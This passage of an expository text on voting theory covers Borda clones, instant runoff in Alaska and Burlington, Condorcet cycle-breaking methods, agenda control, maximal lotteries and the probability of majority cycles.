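| Share of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

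Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio withdrew, his supporters would move to Kasich, who would win by 60 to 40.

Under the Borda count, a candidate can benefit when a similar candidate enters. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) gives an example in which two voters prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, so Y wins. Then X′ enters, a *clone* of X whom every voter ranks directly below X, and X wins.

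| Voters | 1st (2) | 2nd (1) | 3rd (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | X′ | Y |
| 3 | Y | X | X′ |

X now beats Y by 7 points to 6. On the ballots of X's supporters, the clone ranks between X and Y, which widens X's lead from one point to two. On the other ballots, it ranks below both and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A party could exploit this by nominating several slightly inferior copies of its candidate.

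The trick requires voters to agree about which clone is better. If a fraction *p* of each camp ranks X above X′, X's supporters give X an average lead over Y of 1 + *p* points, and Y's supporters give Y an average lead over X of 2 − *p*. X then overtakes Y only if 2(1 + *p*) is more than 3(2 − *p*), so *p* must be above 0.8. Vote splitting under plurality requires voters to disagree about which clone is better, because a clone whom nobody puts first takes no votes. If everyone preferred X to X′, Y would still win this election under plurality by 3 to 2.

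Maskin nevertheless says that his condition, and so the Borda count, rules out spoilers. He treats a candidate who stays out of the race as one whom every voter ranks last, and he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the winner when some voters move that candidate to first place. His definition does not cover X′, which changes the winner by moving from last place to second on two ballots.

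Using a different point list would not solve the problem of clones. Goto proved that, among consistent rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, only plurality always gives the same result when a clone is added directly below the original on every ballot. If a fixed fraction of voters, however small, prefers the clone, no scoring rule for four or more candidates, except one that always declares a tie, can guarantee the same choice among the original candidates.

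## Counting ranked ballots by elimination

Officials can also count ranked ballots by instant runoff, which eliminates candidates one at a time instead of giving points for each place. Unlike points systems, it copes well with similar candidates. But it can eliminate a candidate whom most voters prefer to the eventual winner, as happened in Alaska in 2022.

### The count, step by step

1. Count each ballot for the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race.
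2. If one candidate has more than half of the ballots in the count, that candidate wins.
3. Otherwise, eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots and return to step 1.

Many voters do not rank every candidate. Once all the candidates ranked on a ballot have been eliminated, the ballot is *exhausted* and leaves the count, so "more than half" in step 2 means more than half of the remaining ballots. According to the Alaska Division of Elections (2022), Alaska's officials continue eliminating candidates until two are left, unless someone has a majority of first choices. Continuing past a majority changes the published totals but not the winner, because nobody can overtake a candidate who already has more than half.

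A two-round election also ends with a contest between two candidates, but it eliminates all the others at once. With three candidates and unchanged preferences, the two methods always agree, since each removes only the candidate in last place. With more candidates, someone who starts third under instant runoff can gain votes from those eliminated earlier, as C did with the 55 ballots. In the French presidential election of 2002, the Socialist Lionel Jospin came third with 16.2 percent, 0.7 points behind the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen. Several smaller left-wing candidates together won far more votes than that gap, so transfers would probably have put Jospin in the final. Under France's two-round system, Le Pen advanced instead and lost the second round by 82 percent to 18.

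A separate second round lets people choose between the finalists after learning who they are. Someone who ranked neither finalist has no say in the final count of an instant runoff, but she can choose between them in a second round if she is willing to vote again.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used instant runoff statewide in the 2022 special election for its only US House seat. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. The state later published an anonymous record of the ballots. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) uses this record to work out how many voters chose each ranking, leaving out write-in candidates.

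| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

In Alaska's 2022 special election, no candidate had a majority of the 188,582 first choices, so Begich, who had the fewest, was eliminated. Palin received 27,053 of his ballots and Peltola 15,467, while 11,290 were exhausted. Peltola won the final round by 91,266 to 86,026, or 51.5 percent of the remaining ballots. Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that this was only 48.4 percent of the first-round ballots, so instant runoff does not guarantee a winner with a majority of everyone who voted. The exhausted ballots probably did not decide the result,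 because Palin would have needed 73 percent of them to win, and she received only 64 percent of the Begich ballots that did transfer.

The same records show how each pair of candidates would have done head to head.

| Contest | Votes | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 52.5% |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 61.4% |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 51.5% |

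Begich was eliminated first, although he was the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each rival head to head. The 21,272 people who ranked only Palin did not choose between Begich and Peltola. About 70 percent of them would have had to favour Peltola for her to beat Begich head to head, but among Palin's supporters who did choose, nine in ten preferred Begich.

Republicans objected to the result. Tom Cotton, a senator from Arkansas, called the rule "a scam to rig elections" and complained that 60 percent of Alaskans had voted for a Republican, according to Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin*. Cotton blamed exhausted ballots, but Palin lost because many of Begich's supporters preferred Peltola to her. His point about Republican support is stronger, since more voters preferred Begich, a Republican, to Peltola than preferred Peltola to him.

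### How a compromise candidate is squeezed out

Begich was the second choice of 81,456 voters, more than four times as many as ranked Peltola second. None of these second choices for Begich counted, because the voters' first choices, Peltola and Palin, both reached the final round. Officials eliminated Begich based on first choices alone, in which he trailed Palin by 5,163 votes.

Candidates in the middle are especially vulnerable to this. In a simple example, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and each prefers the nearest candidate. If the candidates stand at 35, 50 and 65, the middle one is nearest only to voters between 42.5 and 57.5. She is eliminated first, with 15 percent of the first choices, although she would beat either rival by 57.5 to 42.5. If her rivals move outwards equally, she survives once each is more than a third of the line away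 from her, and then she wins. The rule therefore disadvantages a centrist most when her rivals are fairly moderate too, and does not simply favour extremists.

The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, followed the same pattern as Alaska's. When three candidates remained, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated and Kiss beat Wright with 51.5 percent, but according to the ballots, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by about 54 percent to 46 and Wright by about 56 to 44. Plurality would have done worse by electing Wright, who led on first choices but would have lost to either of the others head to head. Burlington repealed instant runoff in 2010 and later brought it back. When Graham-Squire and McCune wrote about Alaska, they knew of no other American election in which the rule had failed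 to elect a Condorcet winner, though the ballots from many elections are not public.

One defence of these results is that a winner should be many people's favourite, not just acceptable to most. Peltola had about 22,000 more first choices than Begich. The argument is somewhat persuasive against a candidate like E among the 55 ballots, who had the fewest first choices, but less so against Begich, who was the favourite of 29 percent. The final round also counts a second choice the same as a first, and Peltola needed her 15,467 transfers to win it.

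Begich would have won under the Borda count, by 189,076 points to Peltola's 170,717, if candidates left off a ballot got no points. Clelland thinks that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like. For Begich to win, more than a third of the voters who ranked a second choice would have had to approve of that candidate too, and voters tended to approve of few candidates in the approval elections that Fargo and St. Louis held between 2020 and 2022.

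### When extra support costs the election

A rule is *monotonic* if ranking the winner higher, and changing nothing else, can never make that candidate lose. Instant runoff is not monotonic, as Graham-Squire and McCune show using the Alaskan ballots. They first have 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin rank Peltola first and Palin second instead, and then have 6,000 voters who ranked Palin, Begich and Peltola, in that order, stay at home.

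| | Actual ballots | 6,000 move to Peltola | 6,000 stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first choices | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first choices | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first choices | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Out first | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola beats Palin, 91,266 to 86,026 | Begich beats Peltola, 87,859 to 85,451 | Begich beats Peltola, 81,859 to 79,451 |

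Peltola could beat Palin but not Begich, so she needed Palin to finish ahead of him. In the middle column, Peltola gains 6,000 supporters from Palin and loses the election, because Palin is then eliminated first and Peltola faces Begich in the final round. This happens only if between 5,163 and 8,408 voters switch. If fewer switch, Begich is still eliminated first, and if more do, Peltola has enough votes to beat Begich as well.

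The last column shows a *no-show paradox*. When the 6,000 people stay at home, their second choice wins, but when they vote, they help elect the candidate they ranked last. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no earlier case in an American instant-runoff election, and of only two earlier failures of monotonicity. One was in Burlington, where Kiss would have lost if about 750 of Wright's supporters had ranked Kiss first instead.

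No campaign could sensibly plan to win fewer supporters, since it would have to know the order of elimination in advance. The failures matter more as a question of fairness, because people who vote sincerely expect that their ballot will not help the candidate they like least. Instant runoff guarantees this only when there are two candidates, where it is the same as ordinary majority rule and so meets May's condition of positive responsiveness.

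### Minor candidates

The main argument for instant runoff is that a minor candidate seldom spoils the result. After the first elimination, every ballot still in the count goes to the same candidate as it would have if the eliminated candidate had never stood. The same person wins either way, as long as voters rank the others in the same order. Under plurality, a candidate with 2 percent of the vote can change the winner by splitting the vote.

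A losing candidate can spoil an instant runoff only by outlasting someone who would otherwise have won, as Palin did to Begich and Wright did to Montroll. The rule therefore protects strong candidates from weak ones, but not from other strong candidates. In 2024, when Palin was not running, Begich won the seat from Peltola with 51.3 percent in the final round.

Even the protection against weak candidates splitting the vote depends on their supporters ranking someone else. In November 2026 Begich defended his seat against Bill Hill, an independent endorsed by the Democratic Party. Begich led Hill 136,402 to 119,899 in first choices, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*. Another 22,734 people chose Eric Hafner, who ran as a Democrat while in prison in New York. Transfers cut Begich's lead by more than half, and he won the final round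 140,412 to 133,044, according to HeadTopics' *Division of Elections certifies Alaska election results*.

In *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, an article for the advocacy group FairVote, Huang (2026) finds that 45 percent of Hafner's ballots moved to Hill and 6 percent to Begich. About 11,000 reached neither. If these had split between Hill and Begich in the same proportions as the rest, Hill would have won by roughly a thousand votes. People who rank only one candidate may have no view on the others, so nobody can show that Hill lost because of Hafner, but a minor candidate with 8 percent of first choices was enough to put the result in doubt.

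### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman named a related property in 1987. A rule has *independence of clones* if adding or removing clones of a candidate doesn't change whether the candidate or one of the clones wins, or which other candidate wins if none of them does. Plurality lacks this property because clones split the vote, and the Borda count lacks it too.

Instant runoff passes. Suppose that every voter ranks X and X′ next to each other.

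1. When one of the two goes out, all of its ballots pass to the other, who then has everything a single X would have had.
2. If a third candidate Y goes out while both are still in, Y has fewer votes than either of them. Y therefore has fewer than the two together, and would also have gone out against a single X.

The other candidates are eliminated in the same order with or without the clone, so the result is the same. In the earlier five-voter example, adding a clone gave X a Borda victory over Y. Under elimination, no voter ranks the clone first, so it is eliminated immediately and Y wins by 3 to 2.

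Candidates from the same party are rarely clones in this sense. In August 2022, only half of Begich's supporters ranked Palin, the other Republican, second. If all of them had, Palin would have beaten Peltola by 112,783 to 75,799. The theorem also assumes that voters rank both clones, but some voters list only one candidate.

### Honest and strategic rankings

Officials look at a voter's second choice only after her first choice is eliminated, so ranking a second candidate can never hurt the first. This property is called *later-no-harm*. Ranking a second candidate cannot help the first either, so voters cannot help their favourite by burying a rival. The 56,309 Alaskans who ranked only one candidate in 2022 gained nothing for their favourite by stopping there. The drawback is that a voter's lower choices cannot save a compromise candidate, such as Begich, while her favourite is still in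 the race.

Voters can still gain by ranking someone other than their favourite first, so advice that it is always safe to rank your favourite first is wrong. If 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Begich would have passed Palin by one vote and then beaten Peltola. Those voters would have got their second choice instead of their last.

Finding such an opportunity can be hard when there are many candidates. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether one voter can elect her preferred candidate with a false ranking is *NP-complete* under this rule, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With just three candidates, however, Palin's supporters needed only good polls showing that she would lose the final and that Begich would win it in her place. If the polls had been wrong about Palin, the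 swap could have lost her a seat she was about to win.

### Two candidates named Dan Sullivan

Two candidates named Dan Sullivan ran in Alaska's Senate election of November 2026. One was the incumbent Republican, Dan S. Sullivan, and the other was Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher from Petersburg. Peltola and another Republican, Gerald Heikes, also ran. IBTimes UK's *How Did Alaska End up With Two Dan Sullivans* (2026) reports that the state's elections director disqualified the teacher in June, but the courts put him back on the ballot because the law did not require candidates to run in good faith. The ballot labelled the senator as a Republican and the incumbent, and gave no party for the teacher.

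Peltola won with 144,583 first choices, or 50.14 percent, to the senator's 132,022, or 45.78 percent, in the certified result. Heikes had 2.12 percent and the second Sullivan 1.65 percent. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, puts the second Sullivan's total at 4,765 votes. (Gooding also prints slightly lower counts for the two leaders, which do not quite fit the certified percentages.)

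Because Peltola had a majority of first choices, officials made no transfers. She cleared the threshold by only about 400 votes, but when Huang unofficially ran the eliminations on the ballot records, Peltola still won by 52.1 percent to 47.9. Of the 4,765 ballots that ranked the second Sullivan first, 34 percent would have ended up with Peltola and 23 percent with the senator. Even with all of those votes, the senator would have been nearly 7,800 short.

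Less than a week before election day, the New York Times reported that Peltola's campaign had helped recruit the second Sullivan to draw votes from the senator. The report relied partly on text messages and on interviews with a former campaign manager who later sought to recant, according to WFTV's *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026). Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that Peltola, the second Sullivan and the Democrats' Senate campaign committee all denied the allegations. State and federal criminal investigations were still open when the senator conceded on November 24. The Justice Department had sued to block certification if he lost, but a judge dismissed the case and the department dropped its appeal.

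Lawyers for the state had argued that voters who couldn't tell the two Sullivans apart could rank both. That would have worked, because the ballot would have passed to the senator once the teacher was eliminated. But it would not have helped someone who mistook the teacher for the senator and ranked only the teacher. Recruiting or promoting spoilers is generally legal in Alaska, and NPR's *Mary Peltola flips Alaska's Senate seat into Democrats' column* reports that groups aligned with the two parties spent more than $2 million in 2026 to influence who was on the ballot.

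### The attempts at repeal

Alaskans had adopted instant runoff in 2020, with 50.6 percent of the vote, as part of a package that also required groups to disclose more about their donors and created an open primary. In that primary, each voter picks one candidate and the top four advance regardless of party. Palin was the first to sign a petition for repeal. The repeal failed in 2024 by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, according to the recount results in the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024). A second attempt failed by a wider margin in November 2026, when 53.82 percent voted to keep the system.

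KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* sets out the arguments of both campaigns. Supporters of repeal said the system confused voters and invited manipulation. They pointed to Hafner, to the second Sullivan, and to Tom Begich, a Democrat who left the governor's race after coming second in the primary. Opponents of repeal said the system rewarded cooperation and moderation and made minor candidates less likely to spoil a result.

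The examples of manipulation concern the primary at least as much as the elimination count, since Hafner and the second Sullivan reached the final ballot by finishing in the top four. They are also evidence that spoilers still matter. The parties have sometimes pressed trailing candidates to withdraw before the general election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026). The parties would have little reason to do this if they trusted voters to rank every candidate on their side.

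Bethany Marcum, who ran the 2026 repeal campaign, blamed its defeat on money and on a more moderate midterm electorate. Her side raised $2.5 million and its opponents raised $10.4 million, according to HeadTopics' *'A large and growing mandate'*. Money cannot be the whole explanation, because the system's defenders barely won in 2024 after outspending their opponents by about 100 to one, according to Alaska Public Media's *Ranked choice repeal ballot measure now failing by just 45 votes* (2024). Scott Kendall, who helped write the 2020 measure, agreed with Marcum that midterm voters are slightly less partisan. Some supporters of repeal want to try again in 2028, a presidential election year.

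## Counting ranked ballots by head-to-head contests

Instant runoff eliminated Begich in August 2022, although he would have beaten both Peltola and Palin in head-to-head contests. A *Condorcet method* is a rule that always elects the candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, if there is one. It also needs a way to choose a winner when there is no such candidate.

### The table of contests

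A ranked ballot contains a vote in every head-to-head contest, so officials can fill in a table like the one for the 55 ballots by adding one to a cell for each pair that a voter ranks. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contests among *n* candidates, so three candidates make three contests and ten make 45. A voter who leaves a candidate off her ballot in effect ranks that candidate below everyone on it. If she leaves off two, she casts no vote between them. Each polling station can fill in its own table, and officials then add the tables together.

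Foley and Maskin (2025) make the case for Condorcet methods with three imaginary candidates.

| Share of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

These ballots give the following table, in which each cell shows the percentage of voters who prefer the candidate on the left to the one at the top.

| | Red | Purple | Blue |
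|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 45 | 70 |
| Purple | 55 | – | 70 |
| Blue | 30 | 30 | – |

Purple beats both rivals, but Red wins under plurality, runoff and instant-runoff voting. Foley and Maskin mainly argue that electing Red overrides the 55 percent of voters who prefer Purple. This objection applies to any winner except a Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to each other candidate. Foley and Maskin add that Purple is a compromise between two camps that each rank the other's candidate last.

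A Condorcet winner also remains one if any rival withdraws, because the results of the other contests stay the same. Under the Borda count, a rival's withdrawal can change the winner, as C's did in the 55-ballot example.

The main objection is that a Condorcet winner may be few people's first choice. Purple has the fewest first choices of the three candidates, and with four candidates the winner may have none. For example, if three voters each have a different favourite and all rank the same fourth candidate second, that candidate beats each favourite by 2 to 1.

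Suppose 49 voters rank Red, Purple, Blue, another 49 rank Blue, Purple, Red, and two put Purple first. Purple beats each rival by 51 to 49. Whether this is a bad result depends on how much voters like their second choice, which rankings don't record. If voters would rate their first choice 10, their second 9 and their last 0, Purple's ratings total about 900 and Red's about 500. If they would rate their second choice only 1, Purple's total is about 120 and Red's about 490. Ignoring how strongly voters feel is therefore a serious objection, but it applies equally to majority rule between two candidates. It also isn't a reason to count only first choices, since those are the same in both cases.

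### A majority cycle

The greater difficulty, which Condorcet himself found, is that sometimes no candidate beats all the others. The American Mathematical Society gives an example with 39 voters.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A | B | C |
| 14 | B | C | A |
| 12 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 25 to 14, B beats C by 27 to 12, and C beats A by 26 to 13, a result called a *majority cycle*. This can happen even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Whoever wins, at least 25 of the 39 voters prefer the same other candidate to the winner.

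The example comes from taking one ranking and repeatedly moving its last candidate to the top. The same method produces a cycle with any larger number of candidates.

### Control of the agenda

Legislatures often vote on two options at a time, with the winner of each vote facing the next option. On the 39 ballots, the order in which the options are put to a vote determines which one wins.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
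|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 25–14 | C beats A, 26–13 | C |
| B beats C, 27–12 | A beats B, 25–14 | A |
| C beats A, 26–13 | B beats C, 27–12 | B |

The option that enters last always wins, so the person who sets the agenda can pick the winner. Voters who know the whole agenda can look ahead, but that person can still get any result by choosing a different order. If A faces B first, A would then lose to C, while B would beat C, so a vote for A is in effect a vote for C. The 13 voters who rank A, B, C should therefore support B in the first vote, and B wins both votes by 27 to 12. By the same reasoning, C wins under the second order and A under the third.

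Agenda control looks even more powerful when options differ in several ways at once, such as in levels of taxes and defence spending. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated options as points in a space where each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never an unbeatable point. He proved that without one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to nearly all continuous preferences, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

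The chain can even end at an option that everyone likes less than the starting point. Suppose three people each care only about their own share of $100, and the chair offers these divisions in turn.

| Proposal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $34 | $33 | $33 | |
| 1 | $50 | $50 | $0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | $60 | $0 | $10 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | $0 | $10 | $20 | 2 and 3 |

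Each proposal wins by 2 to 1, but after three votes everyone has less than at the start and $70 has gone to waste.

The theorem favours the chair by assuming that the chair knows everyone's preferences and that voters vote sincerely at every step, even when they barely prefer one option to the other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the last vote. The chair can then pass only a proposal that beats the status quo directly. In the example, all three people would vote to restore the original division.

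Even without that protection, moving away from the centre can take an impractical number of votes. Feld and colleagues measured the difficulty with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The smaller the yolk, the more steps the chair needs to reach an extreme point, and the more wildly the proposals must swing. Agenda setters therefore have power when there is a cycle, but a typical legislature is more likely to end up near the centre than at an arbitrary point.

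### Ways to break a cycle

Condorcet methods agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner and differ in how they handle cycles. The table shows the results of six of these methods on the 39 ballots. The *margin* of a win is the winner's votes minus the loser's. Here, A beats B by 11, B beats C by 15 and C beats A by 13.

| Method | Steps | Result on the 39 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Subtract each candidate's losses from their wins and elect the highest score. | Everyone has one win and one loss, so all three tie. |
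| Minimax | Find each candidate's worst defeat and elect the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. | The worst defeats are 13 for A, 11 for B and 15 for C, so B wins. |
| Ranked pairs | Take the wins from largest to smallest. Keep each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. | Keep B over C and C over A, and reject A over B. B wins. |
| Schulze | Link wins into chains, each as strong as its smallest margin. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than any chain back. | B reaches A through C with strength 13, against 11 for A's direct win. B also ranks above C, by 15 to 11, and wins. |
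| Kemeny | For every possible ranking, count the head-to-head votes that agree with it. Elect the top candidate of the ranking with the most. | B, C, A has 27 + 26 + 14 = 67 votes, against 65 for A, B, C and 63 for C, A, B. B wins. |
| Split Cycle | Mark the smallest win in every cycle, then discard all the marked wins together. Elect whoever has no remaining defeat. | Discard A over B. C still defeats A and B still defeats C, so B wins. |

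Instant runoff elects A instead. C has the fewest first choices, and C's 12 ballots then give A a 25–14 victory over B.

The argument for B is that it is the closest to being a Condorcet winner. B would beat both other candidates if six voters moved B above A, whereas A would need seven such changes and C eight. With three candidates and unequal margins, every method in the table except Copeland's in effect ignores the smallest win, so those methods always agree. Other methods may differ from them. Duncan Black proposed using the Borda count whenever there is a cycle. On these ballots that also elects B, by 41 points to 38 each for A and C, but in a similar cycle from Foley and Maskin, Black's method and minimax elect different candidates.

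Kemeny's method has a separate justification, which resembles Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and voters judge each pair of candidates independently, with the same probability, above one half, of being right. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that Kemeny's ranking is then the one most likely to have produced the votes. If that probability is 0.6, these votes are 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely if the correct ranking is B, C, A as if it is A, B, C. The argument has little force where there is no correct ranking. Kemeny's method can be hard to compute with many candidates, because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly.

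With four or more candidates, the methods in the table can disagree. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) describes an election in which A, B and C beat one another in a circle by three votes each, and all three beat D by one vote. Minimax elects D, who loses every contest, because D's worst defeat is the smallest. Minimax and Copeland's method also lack independence of clones, the property that protects instant runoff from the effects of similar candidates. Ranked pairs has this property if ties between margins are handled carefully, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that Schulze's method does too.

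Holliday and Pacuit designed Split Cycle to keep that protection and add two others. If X would win without Y in the race, and a majority prefers X to Y, then X still wins when Y enters. And if X is winning, extra voters who rank X first can't make X lose. Ranked pairs and Schulze provide neither protection. Split Cycle always leaves at least one candidate undefeated, because it discards the smallest win in every cycle, so the remaining defeats can't form a cycle.

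However, Split Cycle sometimes leaves several winners, so the group needs a tiebreak. In simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, this happened in only about 1 percent more elections than under Schulze. Holliday and Pacuit also found that, in elections with up to 1,001 voters where Schulze left fewer winners than Split Cycle, Schulze broke the rule about new candidates more than half the time. This is a good argument for Split Cycle if the group can hold a second vote, though it is weaker if a coin toss will settle the tie.

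A losing candidate can still affect who wins under any of these methods. Without C, A would beat B by 25 to 14, but with C in the race, most of the methods elect B. Holliday and Pacuit do not count C as a spoiler, because most voters prefer C to A, which is a reason for the group not to elect A.

Foley and Maskin consider the choice between methods fairly unimportant because cycles are rare in practice, except that some methods invite dishonest voting. In their example, if Red's supporters rank Purple last, Blue beats Purple by 75 to 25, Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Red beats Blue by 70 to 30. The honest ballots had a Condorcet winner, but these ballots produce a cycle. Its smallest win is Purple's over Red, so minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all elect Red. Blue's supporters can prevent this by ranking Purple first, which gives her 55 percent of first choices, but they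 have to anticipate the tactic. Foley and Maskin say that a carefully designed method can resist such tactics, and they list the size of the threat in practice as an open question. Red would have won an instant runoff with honest ballots, so in this case the worst that burying can do under a Condorcet method is elect the same candidate.

### Choosing by lottery

A *maximal lottery* gives each candidate a probability of winning instead of picking a single winner from the cycle. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Kreweras first considered these lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984.

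The definition uses a game. Two players each name a candidate in secret, and the player whose candidate wins the head-to-head contest collects the margin from the other. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*. On the 39 ballots, the player who chooses the row receives these amounts:

| | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +11 | −13 |
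| B | −11 | 0 | +15 |
| C | +13 | −15 | 0 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same choice. The safe strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent no profitable reply. Those probabilities are the maximal lottery. If they are *a*, *b* and *c*, an opponent gains on average

- 11*b* − 13*c* by naming A,
- 15*c* − 11*a* by naming B,
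- 13*a* − 15*b* by naming C.

All three are zero when *a*, *b* and *c* are in the ratio 15 to 13 to 11, so A gets 15/39 (38 percent), B 13/39 (33 percent) and C 11/39 (28 percent). With these shares, naming A gains (11 × 13 − 13 × 11)/39 = 0, naming B gains (15 × 11 − 11 × 15)/39 = 0, and naming C gains (13 × 15 − 15 × 13)/39 = 0. Each candidate therefore ties with the lottery on average. For example, if someone picks a voter at random and draws a candidate from the lottery, the voter is as likely to prefer B to that candidate as to prefer that candidate to B.

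Each candidate's chance depends on the contest between the other two. A's 15 is B's margin over C. If that margin grew, naming B would score more against C, so the lottery would have to give a larger chance to A, who beats B. A therefore has the best chance here, even though most of the other methods elect B.

By a result in game theory, a maximal lottery always exists. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is only one if the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks candidates equally. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. Adding a clone only divides the original's share, so a party gains nothing by nominating copies. If two groups would separately choose the same lottery, they also choose it together, which is a version of the consistency condition that Borda's defenders use against head-to-head methods. *Evaluating Agents using Social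 Choice Theory* (2023) cites a 2016 proof that no other method combines this consistency with a strong form of protection against clones. Because of these properties, researchers have considered maximal lotteries as a target for training AI systems, which a later section discusses.

Critics can object that a public decision should not depend on chance. The draw could elect C, even though 27 of the 39 voters prefer B to C. Defenders can reply that a majority would also object to any other winner, and that chance is sometimes unavoidable. If each of the three groups had 13 voters, the candidates' positions would be identical, and no rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally could choose a winner without a random tiebreak.

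But the groups here are not equal, and someone who thinks B's smaller defeat is a good reason to elect B will see no need to draw lots. Chance is also easier to accept when a group makes many similar decisions, because each side then wins some of the time. In a single presidential election, the losers would take little comfort from having had a 28 percent chance of winning. Ancient Athens chose many officials by lot, so public attitudes can differ, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a warning that the public would have to be consulted, and perhaps educated, before anyone used the method.

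Changing a few votes can also change a lottery sharply. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that small shifts in the mix of voters can move the probabilities even if every contest keeps the same winner. The change is largest when a contest's winner changes. With one voter for each of the three rankings in the cycle, every candidate has a one-third chance. If the voter who ranks C, A, B swaps C and A, A becomes the Condorcet winner and is certain to win.

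### The chance of a cycle in random ballots

The standard estimate of how often cycles occur assumes *impartial culture*, meaning that each voter chooses independently and is equally likely to pick any ranking. With three candidates, three voters can vote in 6³ = 216 equally likely ways. A cycle occurs only if the voters choose the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, one each, or the three reverse rankings. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6 percent.

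With three candidates and a large electorate, the chance that no candidate beats both others head-to-head is about 8.8 percent if each voter is equally likely to rank the candidates in any order. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of candidates, and the calculation for three is short.

1. A random voter puts A above both rivals a third of the time, below both a third of the time, and between them otherwise. A's leads over B and over C therefore have a correlation of ⅓ + ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓.
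2. With many voters, the two leads approximately follow a joint normal distribution. The probability that both are positive is ¼ + arcsin(⅓)/2π, or about 30.4 percent.
3. B and C have the same chance of beating both rivals, and only one candidate can do it. There is a Condorcet winner 3 × 30.4 = 91.2 percent of the time and a cycle the other 8.8 percent.

The same formula gives 17.5 percent for four candidates. The figures also depend on what "random" means. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) instead treats every possible set of totals for the six rankings of three candidates as equally likely, which gives 6.25 percent. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that cycles become much more common under impartial culture when all the contests are nearly tied. With three candidates, the eight possible combinations of results are then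 about equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so the chance is about one in four.

The 8.8 percent figure is a benchmark for comparing rules and checking simulations. It does not predict how often cycles occur in real elections, because real electorates lean towards some candidates. If each of 10,000 voters has a 52 percent chance of preferring A to B and the same chance of preferring A to C, A's share in each contest will typically vary by only about half a percentage point. A is then almost certain to beat both, so a cycle is very unlikely. Cycles are impossible if all voters judge the candidates by their place on a single left–right line, as the next section explains. Cycles can also be much more likely than 8.8 percent. If the 10,000 voters chose at random among only the three rankings in the 39-voter example, a cycle would be almost certain. A later section reports how often cycles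 occur on actual ballots.

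## What no voting rule can do

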